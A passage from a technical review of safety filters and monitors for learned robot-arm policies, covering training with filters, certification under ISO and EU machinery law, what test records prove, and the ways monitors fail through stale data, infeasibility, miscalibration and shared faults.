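The theorem covers the policy and filter together, and the policy may be unsafe without the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to "action aliasing". If the speed limit near a wall is 0.2 m/s, for example, a clipping filter reduces requests for 0.3 m/s and 3 m/s to the same 0.2 m/s. Both requests earn the same reward, so training gives the policy no reason to prefer the slower one. The usual remedy is to penalize the policy in proportion to the size of the correction.

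Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effect of such a penalty on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. They subtracted w times the squared size of each correction from the reward, and started every training episode from a state the filter had certified safe. The table shows the reward for following the path, out of 250 and before any penalty. The last column shows how abruptly the commands changed with the filter on, a sign of chattering.

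| Training | Reward with filter | Reward without filter | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

With a weak penalty, the policy was almost useless without the filter. With w = 10, it kept its average reward, although results varied more between runs, and the commands were much smoother. Every version still broke safety limits when the filter was off. Penalizing violations directly, without a filter in training, scored nearly as well with the filter on (210.3). However, that policy broke limits in 67% of its training steps, compared with about 0.2% for those trained with the filter.

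A policy's reliance on the filter does little harm while the filter works. But engineers may count on the policy's own good behaviour as a second layer of protection, which a reliant policy does not provide. The policy may also behave badly if someone later replaces the filter.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) combined a filter with a safety reward during training so that a humanoid could operate without the filter afterwards. The physical robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. Removing the filter saves computation on the robot but gives up the guarantee that the filter provided.

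### Retraining after each takeover

An older method corrects the policy while the robot is in use. In 2019, Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added retraining to the Simplex architecture:

1. The verified backup takes over when the policy's next command would lead to a state from which the backup could not guarantee safety.
2. While the backup drives, the policy keeps proposing commands that the robot does not carry out. A simulator predicts one step ahead what each would have done.
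3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with these predictions, and gives a large penalty to any command that would have required a takeover.
4. The policy gets control back once the robot is well clear of the boundary.

The penalty in the third step is essential. In a test on balancing a pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each dangerous command during training and trained the policy only on the replacements. When tested without the backup, the policy produced a dangerous command in all 1,000 runs. When they instead included the dangerous commands in training and penalized them, it produced none.

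In a test of the full method, a simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The backup took control 456 times in 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates. Out of 1,000 test runs, the number that would have needed a takeover fell from 100 before retraining to 8 after, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the policy may partly have learned that particular course.

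Retraining does not weaken the safety argument, because the backup does not depend on the policy. But retraining would be harder to apply to a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The simulator would have to predict the next camera images as well as the arm's motion, and someone would have to write a reward for a task that the policy had learned from demonstrations.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ mainly in what the engineer must be able to supply.

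| Remedy | What it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Varied demonstrations | An operator and permission to fine-tune the policy | Detours have to resemble those the filter will cause |
| Training with the filter | A reward, many trials and usually a simulator | The policy may rely on the filter |
| Retraining after takeovers | A reward, a simulator and a verified backup | The policy changes while in use |
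| Braking along the intended path | A fast filter and a policy that tolerates pauses | The arm cannot go around a fixed obstacle |

An engineer who cannot retrain the policy can use only the last option. The PACS filter of Römer and colleagues takes this approach, which suits people and other obstacles that soon move away.

When a fixture blocks the planned path, the arm has to deviate from that path, and varied demonstrations are the most practical remedy for a VLA. The operator does not need to know exactly where the obstacles will be. In Huang and colleagues' tests with obstacles of unfamiliar sizes, types and positions, both kinds of extra demonstration raised the safe success rate by at least 20 percentage points over direct demonstrations.

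Adding the filter to training is easy for a policy already trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. In simulations by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the policies needed far fewer steps to become competent. The researchers recommend keeping the filter on after training, even when the policy has learned to avoid corrections.

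A cell with both people and fixtures may need braking to protect the people and demonstrations of detours to get the arm past the fixtures.

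## What is guaranteed by proof, certification and testing

An engineer who calls a monitor safe may mean that someone has proved a theorem about it, that an assessor has certified it, or that it has passed its tests. These claims rest on different evidence, and one can be true of a monitor when the others are false.

### The proof and its premises

The proofs behind invariant sets, barrier functions and failsafe motions differ in their mathematics, but they can all be laid out in roughly the same way:

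1. The robot starts inside the set.
2. The model bounds the real dynamics, so the arm's response to any command is within the range that the model predicts.
3. Every measurement is within its stated error.
4. The monitor always answers in time.
5. No command reaches the motors without passing through the monitor.
6. The set excludes every harm that matters.

Conclusion: the robot stays in the set, and so does none of those harms.

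The first half of the conclusion follows from the first five premises, by the same kind of induction as for failsafe motions. Premise 1 supplies the starting point. At each later step, premises 2, 3 and 4 ensure that the monitor can find a command in time to keep the robot in the set, and premise 5 ensures that the motors receive it. Premise 6 is needed only for the second half, because staying in the set does not protect people if the set is badly chosen.

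Premises 2 and 3 contain numbers, and a larger allowance for error makes the envelope smaller. In the earlier wall example, a tool moving at 0.5 m/s needed 87.5 mm to stop. Suppose the position reading may be wrong by 5 mm and the speed reading by 0.02 m/s. The monitor must then use the worst case, a speed of 0.52 m/s and a wall 5 mm closer than it appears, so the tool needs 99 mm. If the engineer can guarantee braking at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², the distance rises to 121 mm. A proof can accommodate any bounded error, but the robot must move more slowly as a result.

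Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Engineers can check the starting state by reading the joint angles, and the braking model by measuring stops with the heaviest load. Premise 4 requires a worst-case analysis of computing time, and premise 5 requires tracing every route by which a command could reach the motors. Some theorems make one premise especially demanding. For example, in the theorem for AEGIS, the camera-based filter of Hu and colleagues, the "measurement" in premise 3 includes a vision-language model's choice of which object to avoid.

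All the premises have to hold at once. If each of the first five has a 1% chance of failing during a shift, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 5%. Making the most reliable premise more reliable hardly lowers that figure.

### Harm inside the envelope

Premise 6 is the hardest to support because no calculation can show that a list of harms is complete. Suppose an arm fits fuses into a panel, and the 10 A and 30 A versions have the same shape. If the policy picks the wrong one, the joint angles, speeds and forces are the same as with the right one. The envelope is a set of permitted pairs of states and commands, so if the state contains only those quantities, no envelope can permit the correct insertion and forbid the wrong one.

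Adding more information to the state can fix this. For example, if a scanner reads a code on each fuse, the monitor can block the insertion unless the code matches the order. But the proof then depends on the scanner working and the labels being printed correctly, so premise 3 is harder to satisfy.

An engineer could write a rule against handing someone a knife blade first, because the arm's state already includes the gripper's orientation. To enforce the rule, the monitor would also need input identifying the object as a knife, which end is the blade and where the person is standing. The semantic filters described earlier get this information from camera images, which makes premise 3 depend on learned models.

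A force limit can also miss damage at low force. If a limit of 20 N protects a plastic housing but the rubber seal inside it folds over at 6 N, the arm can ruin the seal without reaching the limit. Lowering the limit to 5 N would protect the seal but might prevent the part from going in. A better check compares force with depth. If good insertions take 10 to 12 N at a depth of 3 mm, a reading of 7 N at that depth may mean that the seal has slipped out of its groove. The seal may already be damaged by then, so this check is better at detecting bad parts than at preventing them.

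The proof also does not guarantee that the robot will complete its task. If the arm starts at rest, a monitor that rejects every command satisfies the first five premises. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the filter prevented every collision, but one of the policies finished only one run in 20. Computer scientists call "nothing bad happens" a safety property and "something good eventually happens" a liveness property, and each needs its own proof. When an unfinished task is itself a harm, such as when an arm stops with half the glue applied, it belongs under premise 6.

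### Performance levels

Certification mostly supports premises 3, 4 and 5, which require sensors, computers and wiring to work as designed. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, assigns each safety function a performance level (PL) based on how often it may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when needed.

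| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures, at the worst permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

These times are for one machine running continuously. A fleet of a thousand arms that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulates 4 million hours, so at the worst rate for PL d, about four arms would lose the safety function each year.

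Nobody waits 114 years to confirm such a rate. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the components, the way the components are connected, and the share of faults that the system detects by itself. For example, suppose a single channel (one sensor, one computer and one relay) fails dangerously at a rate λ of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in 30 years. That is PL b. Now add a second channel that can also stop the arm, and test both every T = 24 hours. The function is lost only if both channels fail between two tests. If the failures are independent, this happens at a rate of about

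λ²T = (3.8 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

which is far better than PL e requires. In practice, some faults disable both channels at once, such as overheating in a shared cabinet. If these make up just 2% of each channel's failures, they add 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 200 times as much as the independent failures.

Software is a common cause of this kind, because two computers running the same program make the same mistake at the same moment. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), explains that functional safety began with random hardware failures and shifted towards systematic ones as software took over. A systematic failure comes from an error in the design or the development process, and only a change to the design or process removes it. Nobody can calculate its rate from component data. Standards therefore regulate how a team specifies,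 writes and tests safety software, and an assessor checks that the team followed the rules.

A PL d rating on a workspace limit means that the limit will rarely stop working, but it does not show that the installer put the boundary in the right place.

### What ISO 10218 certifies

Robot makers apply these grades through ISO 10218, whose first part covers the arm and its controller. According to ISO, the 2025 edition clarifies the functional-safety requirements, divides robots into two classes for those requirements, and includes a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert. It also adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. A binding annex covers the safety functions, and another sets out how to measure stopping time and distance, which gives engineers a standard way to obtain the numbers for premise 2.

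The first part of the standard treats a robot as an incomplete machine. The second part covers the complete machine, which also includes the gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding equipment. The standard does not use the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm may be safe to work beside until someone fits it with a blade. Whoever installs a certified arm therefore still has to assess the complete machine.

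No clause in the first part of the standard is devoted to learned control. This is less of a problem than it might be, because a speed limit in the arm's controller works the same way whether the command came from a script or a neural network. The scope is a bigger restriction, because the standard applies only to workplaces where the public is kept out and the operators are working adults. A certificate under it therefore does not cover an arm in a home or a café.

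### A conventional safety function around an AI

TR 5469 covers three cases: AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop a safety function, and a safety function without AI that guards equipment controlled by AI. A hand-engineered monitor beneath a learned policy is an example of the third.

The report also gives a scheme for classifying how a system uses AI:

- **Level A:** the AI runs inside the safety-related system. A camera-based envelope would be at this level if anyone relied on it to protect people.
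- **Level B:** the AI helps only during development, for instance by writing some of the monitor's code.
- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **Level D:** the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because the two are sufficiently separated.

A learned policy belongs at level C or D, depending on how often it triggers the safety function as well as how the two are connected. ISO/IEC give an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act as an example of level C. The frequency matters because a failed safety function does no harm until it is needed. If the policy reaches its limits once a year, a daily test will probably find the fault first, but if it reaches them every minute, the fault is likely to cause a violation within a minute. For level D, the example is a policy confined to its own partition of a computer so that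 it cannot interfere with the safety function. Even then, a policy that constantly reaches its limits looks more like level C.

TR 5469 is guidance and contains no requirements that an assessor could certify against. It states that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide the requirements. ISO/IEC deleted the original single-document project in May 2024 and replaced it with a series. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the first part from the German standards body DIN, confirms that the scope still includes safety functions "based on non-AI technology" that protect a system using AI. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is complete, a manufacturer has to argue from the older standards, which is much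 easier if the monitor contains no AI.

### What engineers can buy

The simpler parts of an envelope are sold with a safety rating, but most of the methods in the previous sections are research software.

| Envelope function | Form in which it exists |
|---|---|
| Limits on joint range, joint speed and tool speed | Safety-rated, in many arm controllers |
| Fixed workspace boundaries | Safety-rated, in many arm controllers |
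| Limits on stopping time and stopping distance | Safety-rated, on some arms |
| Limits on force, power and momentum | Safety-rated, on arms meant for work near people |
| Slowing or stopping when someone approaches | Safety-rated, with a scanner or built-in sensors |
| Barrier filters for learned policies | Research software |
| Failsafe motions checked against a person's reachable set | Research software |
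| Force limits that tighten on contact | Research software |
| Envelopes drawn from images by learned models | Research software |

Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* (2026) describes the MR-1, an arm with a top speed of 10 m/s that adjusts its speed when its built-in sensors detect moving objects nearby. A Finnish certification company certified it to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, and the manufacturer states that all its safety features meet PL d. The manufacturer also counts 47 safety functions, compared with 17 on the most common competing robots. The count is a poor measure of how much protection the arm offers, because one manufacturer may list as three functions what another lists as one.

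The obvious way to combine the two groups is to run a research filter above safety-rated limits, which still hold if the filter makes a mistake. This works well for fixed boundaries and speeds, but less well near people, because the rated function is usually more cautious than the filter. The reachable-set methods described earlier let an arm keep working with someone 0.2 m away, but they do not help if a rated scanner stops the arm whenever anyone comes within a metre or two. To benefit from the filter, the engineer has to either get it certified or use rated force and power limits as the lower layer, which allow contact only at low speed.

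### The EU Machinery Regulation

EU law gives manufacturers another reason to keep learning out of the monitor. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive and will apply from 20 January 2027. There is no transitional period, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a guide from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. The regulation exempts machines made specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, which probably covers many of the experiments in the previous sections.

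The regulation has two lists of products that need special assessment. Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), an independent body must assess everything in Part A. Part B includes "logic units to ensure safety functions", the natural category for a conventional monitor sold separately. According to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG, products in Part B need an independent assessment only if the manufacturer has not fully applied the harmonised standards, which the EU recognizes as a way of meeting the law.

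Whether a robot with a learned policy falls under Part A depends on the phrase "ensuring safety functions". A policy that only picks up parts does not ensure a safety function, but a neural network that decides when to stop for a person does. If the manufacturer puts every safety function in a hand-engineered monitor, the policy does not bring the machine into Part A, however large or opaque it is. The manufacturer may still need an outside assessor if the monitor is unusual, such as a filter that solves an optimization problem every millisecond, and no harmonised standard covers it.

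The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after delivery, which excludes a network with frozen weights. Intertek (2025) argues for a broad reading that includes any trained model, because its behaviour came from learning. This interpretation has no official status, and Intertek stands to gain from it because it sells testing and certification. Still, a manufacturer who relies on the narrow reading may later have to get an assessment for a product already on the market. A monitor without machine learning falls outside the term on either reading.

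The same phrase appears in the regulation's requirements for control systems. A control system with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not cause the machine to perform "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This is close to a legal definition of an envelope. A workspace limit can enforce the movement space, but keeping the machine within its defined task is harder, for the same reasons that premise 6 is hard.

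Manufacturers must also design the control systems of such machines so that they can record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep it for one year after collection. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A policy that retrains itself under a fixed monitor can meet this last requirement more easily than a monitor that adjusts its own limits.

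Owners who change the policy after purchase also benefit from a separate monitor. A change the manufacturer did not plan counts as a "substantial modification" only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and also requires certain kinds of additional protective measures. If the existing monitor already controls the new policy's risks, there is a good argument that the change is not a substantial modification.

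### The 2026 amendment

The European Union has already changed these rules once, before they took effect. Originally, a machine with an AI safety component would have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the detailed high-risk requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, and most of those requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French body concerned with occupational risks, concludes that in principle a manufacturer will no longer need two separate conformity assessments.

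In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that machinery has no equivalent AI-specific rules until the Commission acts. The objection to the timing is weaker than it looks, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products by a year, to the same date of 2 August 2028, and the requirement to keep within a defined movement space will apply from January 2027. The objection to the content is stronger, because nobody yet knows what the Commission will write.

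The amended AI Act's definition of a safety component could cover some learned policies. It includes any component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". A policy that drives a heavy arm does not fulfil a safety function, but its failure could endanger someone. The recitals support a narrow reading, because they exclude AI intended solely for automation or convenience from safety functions. The confederation also notes that the high-risk category applies only if the product is subject to third-party assessment. If the second part of the definition does cover some policies, a manufacturer's best defence will be a monitor that keeps the policy's failures from endangering anyone.

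### What a clean test record shows

Tests examine the whole system at once, including the parts that proofs take for granted and certificates leave out. Their weakness is the small number of runs. If the true chance of a violation is p per run, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

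| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound per run |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 240 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Huang and colleagues ran each combination of task, policy and training data 20 times with the filter on and saw no collisions. Each of those results is still compatible with a collision in one of every seven or eight runs. Römer and colleagues recorded no violations in 120 runs of PACS, their path-braking monitor, on a physical arm, which lowers the upper bound on the violation rate to 2.5%. But that bound applies to the average over four settings, each run 30 times, and the bound for the feeding task alone is 9.5%. At a violation rate of 2.5%, an arm that performs 500 handovers per shift would have about 12 violations in that time.

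Comparing these figures with performance levels requires a rate per hour. If each run lasted a minute, 120 clean runs would be two hours of operation, and the upper bound would be about 1.5 violations per hour. The highest rate permitted for PL d is 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than a million times lower. Showing by testing alone that a system meets that limit would take 3 million hours without a violation. With continuous operation, that is 342 years for one arm, or about three and a half years for a hundred arms. A change to the policy would arguably restart the count, but the certificate for a separate monitor would remain valid.

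The certified rate and the test bound do not show that certified hardware is a million times safer than PACS, mainly because they measure different events. Engineers calculate the certified rate from component data, and it covers faults that disable a safety function. The test result covers violations by the complete system from any cause, even when every component worked as designed. The test bound is also high mostly because two hours is a short time, and the true rate may be far lower.

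Suppose a camera system has PL d hardware, but its software fails to recognize one hand in 1,000, perhaps because of an unusual glove. If people reach into the workspace ten times an hour, the system misses a hand about once every 100 hours. That is 10,000 times the highest hardware failure rate allowed for PL d, even though no hardware has failed. A calculation from component data would not reveal the problem, but a few hundred hours of testing with real workers probably would.

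The bound also assumes that the test runs resemble the situations the robot will meet in use. If nobody wore that kind of glove during the tests, the bound does not apply to it, even after 3,000 clean runs. A violation count based on the filter's own criteria also misses any harm that its rules do not cover. A separate force sensor under the workpiece, or a person who inspects the finished parts, can detect such harms.

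Engineers can learn more from each run by measuring a quantity that a premise depends on than by recording only whether the run was safe. Suppose they stop the arm 59 times from full speed with its heaviest load and record each stopping distance. The chance that all 59 distances are shorter than the distance that 5% of stops exceed is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. They can therefore be 95% confident that at least 95% of stops under those conditions will be no longer than the longest one recorded. Premise 2 requires a bound on every stop, so they still have to add a margin to the longest recorded distance.

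## How the monitor itself fails

A monitor's guarantee depends on assumptions about measurement, timing and wiring, any of which can become false while the program appears to run normally. The monitor may then check every command correctly, but against a distance, tool length or force reading that no longer matches the real robot.

### Old measurements

A check is valid only for the moment when the sensors took their readings. Suppose a camera system locates a person's hand ten times a second and takes 100 ms to process each image. Each position is 100 ms old when it arrives, and the monitor uses it for another 100 ms until the next one replaces it. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 32 cm in those 200 ms. The robot also keeps executing each command until the next check, so if checks are 50 ms apart, the hand can move another 8 cm.

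The usual remedy is to enlarge the hand's reachable set to cover the whole delay. An easy mistake is to count only the processing time, which in this example would cover 16 cm of the 40 cm.

Barrier filters have a related problem with moving obstacles. The filter in Agarwal's multi-link shield treats the hazard as stationary at each step. In one dimension, it lets the gripper approach at up to αh, where h is the gap and α is 10 per second. If the hazard also approaches at speed w, the gap can shrink until h = −w/α, where the negative value means an overlap. The overlap is 5 mm for a hazard moving at 50 mm/s, which a margin around the gripper could absorb, but 160 mm for a hand moving at 1.6 m/s. Adding the hazard's speed to the barrier condition removes the overlap, provided the monitor can measure or bound that speed.

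Slow judgements about what an object is also go out of date. A vision-language model might report that something on the bench is not a person, and a hand might arrive before its next answer. Engineers can make the safety margin widen as the answer ages. One way is to scale the margin by an estimated probability that the object is a person:

p(τ) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)e^(−τ/T)

Here p₁ is the estimate just after the last answer, p₀ is a cautious default, τ is the time since that answer, and T sets how quickly confidence fades. With p₁ = 0.1, p₀ = 0.7, T = 0.5 seconds and a full margin of 100 mm, the margin starts at 10 mm and grows to 48 mm after half a second and 62 mm after a second.

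The clock that measures an answer's age has to start when the camera takes the picture. If the model needs 0.4 seconds to answer and the clock starts when the answer arrives, the monitor will use a margin of 10 mm when it should use 43 mm. The formula also wrongly shrinks the margin without new evidence, because p falls towards 0.7 as a report of a person ages. It would be safer to let age only widen the margin, and to treat a missing or unreadable answer as a person. Even the full 100 mm margin does not cover the 320 mm that a hand can travel in 200 ms, so the monitor still needs a separate allowance for motion.

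The monitor's answer can be late too. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tested a Simplex monitor on a model racing car. Twenty times a second, the monitor computed where the car could be during the next second, first roughly and then more precisely if time allowed. It ran on ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a program will get the processor. With a limit of 10 ms per check, the worst average overrun rate was 1.7%, or about one check every three seconds. With 25 ms, it was 0.07%, or about one every 70 seconds.

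Not every overrun delayed a command, because the car had 50 ms between commands. A real-time operating system would make overruns rarer, but the monitor must also respond safely to a late result. Mehmood and colleagues' decision module, for example, continues with its stored, verified sequence.

### No permitted command

Two safety limits can each be reasonable and still conflict. Suppose a tool is 10 mm from a wall, and a tray on a conveyor, 10 mm behind the tool, is approaching it at 0.3 m/s. A barrier filter with α = 10 lets the tool move towards the wall at no more than 0.1 m/s. To keep the tray from closing the gap too quickly, the filter also requires the tool to move towards the wall at 0.2 m/s or more, so no speed satisfies both limits.

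A limit can also require more deceleration than the motors can deliver. If a tool is 100 mm from a wall and moving toward it at 1.0 m/s, the acceleration filter described earlier, with λ = 10, requires it to decelerate at 7.5 m/s². The robot in that example can brake at only 2 m/s².

In either case the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, and the robot still needs a command. Agarwal's shield logs the event and executes the policy's original command unchecked, which is known as failing open. This keeps an experiment running, but in a production cell it would remove the protection just when the limits are tightest. Agarwal makes no guarantee for the deployed system and treats its lower collision rate as an empirical result.

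The table compares this response with two alternatives. In the first example, the policy requests 0.5 m/s towards the wall and the tool can change speed instantly. In the second, the policy keeps accelerating towards the wall at 2 m/s².

| Response | Tool between wall and tray | Tool too fast for its brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Execute the policy's command | Hits the wall at 0.5 m/s after 20 ms | Hits the wall at 1.18 m/s |
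| Stop as hard as possible | Tray hits the tool at 0.3 m/s after 33 ms | Hits the wall at 0.77 m/s |
| Relax the safety limits equally | Meets the wall and the tray at 0.15 m/s after 67 ms | Hits the wall at 0.77 m/s |

Executing the policy's command is the worst choice in both examples. In the second, it gives the tool more than twice the impact energy of either alternative. The choice between stopping and relaxing the limits depends on what is approaching. If the tray were a person's hand, stopping would usually be better, because the arm would add no speed of its own. With two rigid objects, relaxing the limits makes the first contact gentler but leaves the tool squeezed between them.

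A monitor that enforces two individually valid barrier functions can still let the tool enter a gap where contact becomes unavoidable. Each function keeps the robot inside its own set, but the region where the sets overlap need not be invariant. Methods that always keep a verified stopping maneuver available avoid this problem, as long as their predictions about moving objects hold.

Engineers who use a barrier filter can at least make a controlled stop its default response. They can test this on the bench by giving the solver contradictory limits. The program should also check the solver's status before using its output, because some solvers return their latest guess when they run out of time.

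### Measurement errors

An encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's angle, may slip by half a degree on its shaft. If the tool is 0.8 m from that joint, the monitor's estimate of the tool's position will be off by 7 mm. The readings still change smoothly and agree with the commands, so a check for sudden jumps will not find the error. A second encoder on the joint would reveal it, as would touching the tool to a fixed reference point at the start of each shift.

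Force sensors drift as they warm up, and staff can zero them at the wrong moment. If someone zeroes the sensor while the gripper holds a 0.5 kg part, the sensor reads the part's 4.9 N weight as zero. Once the arm puts the part down, every vertical reading is wrong by that amount. A 10 N limit then lets the arm press with 14.9 N in one direction and stops it at 5.1 N in the other. The program can prevent this by zeroing the sensor only in a known pose with an empty gripper, and by comparing the sensor's readings with forces estimated from the motor currents.

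Engineers can build a known maximum error ε into the barrier condition. For a tool at measured distance d̂ from a wall, the speed limit becomes

v ≤ α(d̂ − ε)

With α = 10, a measured distance d̂ of 20 mm and an error of up to ε = 5 mm, the speed limit falls from 0.20 to 0.15 m/s. The original condition still holds because the real distance is at least d̂ − ε, but the tool may have to stop up to 10 mm from the wall.

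For a whole arm, the measured state also affects the monitor's estimate of how a command will change h. A more general robust condition is

dh/dt − (a + b‖u‖)ε ≥ −αh

where the monitor evaluates h and dh/dt at the measured state. The constants a and b bound how much a state error can distort the calculation, and the allowance grows with the size of the command u. If ε is large, there may be no permitted command near the boundary, which brings back the infeasibility problem.

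The method also requires a true upper bound on the error, not a typical value. When Agarwal's shield tracked a hazard that moved 300 mm, its estimate of the hazard's position was off by about 48 to 50 mm. A 50 mm margin would therefore be too small in many cases, yet even that margin could block much of a cluttered bench.

### Settings that no longer match the robot

The monitor calculates the tool's position from the joint angles and a tool length that someone entered. Suppose the setting is 120 mm, and a technician fits a 200 mm tool without changing it. The envelope's boundary is 30 mm in front of a wall, and the monitor enforces the braking rule from the earlier example:

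v_max = √(0.01 + 4d) − 0.1

where d is the distance it calculates to the boundary. The real tip reaches the boundary when the monitor still calculates 80 mm of free space, so it can cross at up to 0.47 m/s. It reaches the wall 30 mm later. At that point the monitor calculates a distance of 50 mm and permits 0.36 m/s. The tool hits the wall at that speed, and the log shows no violation.

A wrong payload setting has less obvious effects. Suppose the gripper holds 2.5 kg but the setting is 0.5 kg. The controller compensates for too little weight, so with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m the arm sags by about 10 mm. A monitor that estimates contact force from motor torque will be wrong by about 20 N, so it may report a collision in empty space or miss a real one. The heavier load can also lengthen the stopping distance.

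Coordinate frames can change without any change to the software. If someone knocks a camera and turns it by 2 degrees, an object 1 m away appears 35 mm from its real position. The keep-out zone shifts by the same amount, so the arm may pass through the space where the object actually is.

A monitor can also fail when its settings are copied from one machine to another. Musau and colleagues chose a prediction time of one second, partly based on how long their physical car took to stop. They used the same value in simulation, where the tyres had different friction and the car needed a longer prediction time to stay safe. The car collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs, and 53 of those collisions happened at the highest speed with policies trained by imitation. A longer prediction time eliminated these 53 collisions in later tests. The backup controller was another weakness, because the team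 had not verified it.

Physical checks catch many of these errors. After a tool change, the arm can slowly approach a reference surface. A tool 80 mm longer than the configured length will touch it 80 mm early. The arm can weigh a part before carrying it, and a camera can look for a marker fixed to the bench. A tool changer that reads an identity chip can load the right length automatically. The program should not start if the settings differ from those that engineers last tested.

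### Causes shared with the policy

A monitor is most useful when it does not fail at the same time as the policy. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous error in 1% of tasks. If the monitor fails independently and misses one in 1,000 of these errors, one task in 100,000 has a dangerous error that goes undetected. But if half of the policy's errors come from glare that also blinds the monitor, the rate is about one task in 200.

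In Agarwal's physical tests, the policy and the shield used the same external camera and ran on the same laptop. Sharing equipment is reasonable for a small experimental arm, but it exposes both programs to the same faults. If the camera freezes and keeps sending its last picture, the policy and the shield will both treat a moving glass as if it were still where that picture showed it. A watchdog that only checks whether pictures arrive will not detect this. Comparing successive pictures can reveal the fault, because sensor noise normally changes from one picture to the next, even when the scene is still.

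Running the policy and the monitor on one computer also creates delays. Agarwal ran the policy on a laptop's graphics processor and the barrier program on its main processor, so they did not compete directly. But if the control loop waits for each new action chunk, it pauses for about 177 ms, during which a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 28 cm. The monitor should keep running while the policy computes, so that it can still stop the arm.

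When the computer and the motor drives share a power supply, a brief dip in power can restart the computer but leave the drives on. The drives may then continue with the last command. The standard remedy is for the monitor to send a regular signal and for the drives to run only while they receive it. The arm then stops if the computer crashes, a cable is cut or power is lost.

To protect people near the robot, engineers can add a separate sensor of a different kind, such as a safety-rated laser scanner. Two identical cameras would help if one broke, but glare or a blocked view could still affect both.

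### Chattering

Some chattering comes from the filter itself. A barrier filter might check the distance to a wall every 50 ms, with α = 10 per second. If the policy always commands more speed than the filter permits, the tool covers half the remaining distance in each step and approaches the wall smoothly.

Now suppose that each distance reading is one step old. The next distance is then the current one minus half of the previous one. Starting at 20 mm, the distances are

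20, 10, 0, −5, −5, −2.5, 0, 1.25, 1.25 mm

The filter drives the tool 5 mm past the boundary, pulls it back and then lets it advance again. With α = 20, the oscillation would not die out, and the tool would swing 20 mm to either side of the boundary every 0.3 seconds. A delay of one step lowers the earlier limit on α times the step length from 1 to 1/4. In this example, either α could be at most 5, or the filter would have to run at least twice as fast and still have a delay of only one step. The monitor can also predict what the distance will be when the command takes effect.

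Monitors that switch between a policy and a backup controller can chatter, or switch back and forth rapidly. Musau and colleagues returned control to the policy only after its commands had passed 25 consecutive checks, which took 1.25 seconds. A longer wait reduces switching, but each false alarm then leaves the backup controller in control for at least that long.

### False stops

A monitor that often stops the arm needlessly may not stay in use. Suppose a policy performs 500 motions per shift and the monitor wrongly stops 2% of them. If each of those ten false stops takes three minutes to clear, staff lose half an hour per shift. If the policy attempts a dangerous motion only once in 20 shifts, staff see about 200 false stops for every useful one. They may reasonably conclude that the limits are too tight, and the simplest responses are to widen them or switch the monitor off.

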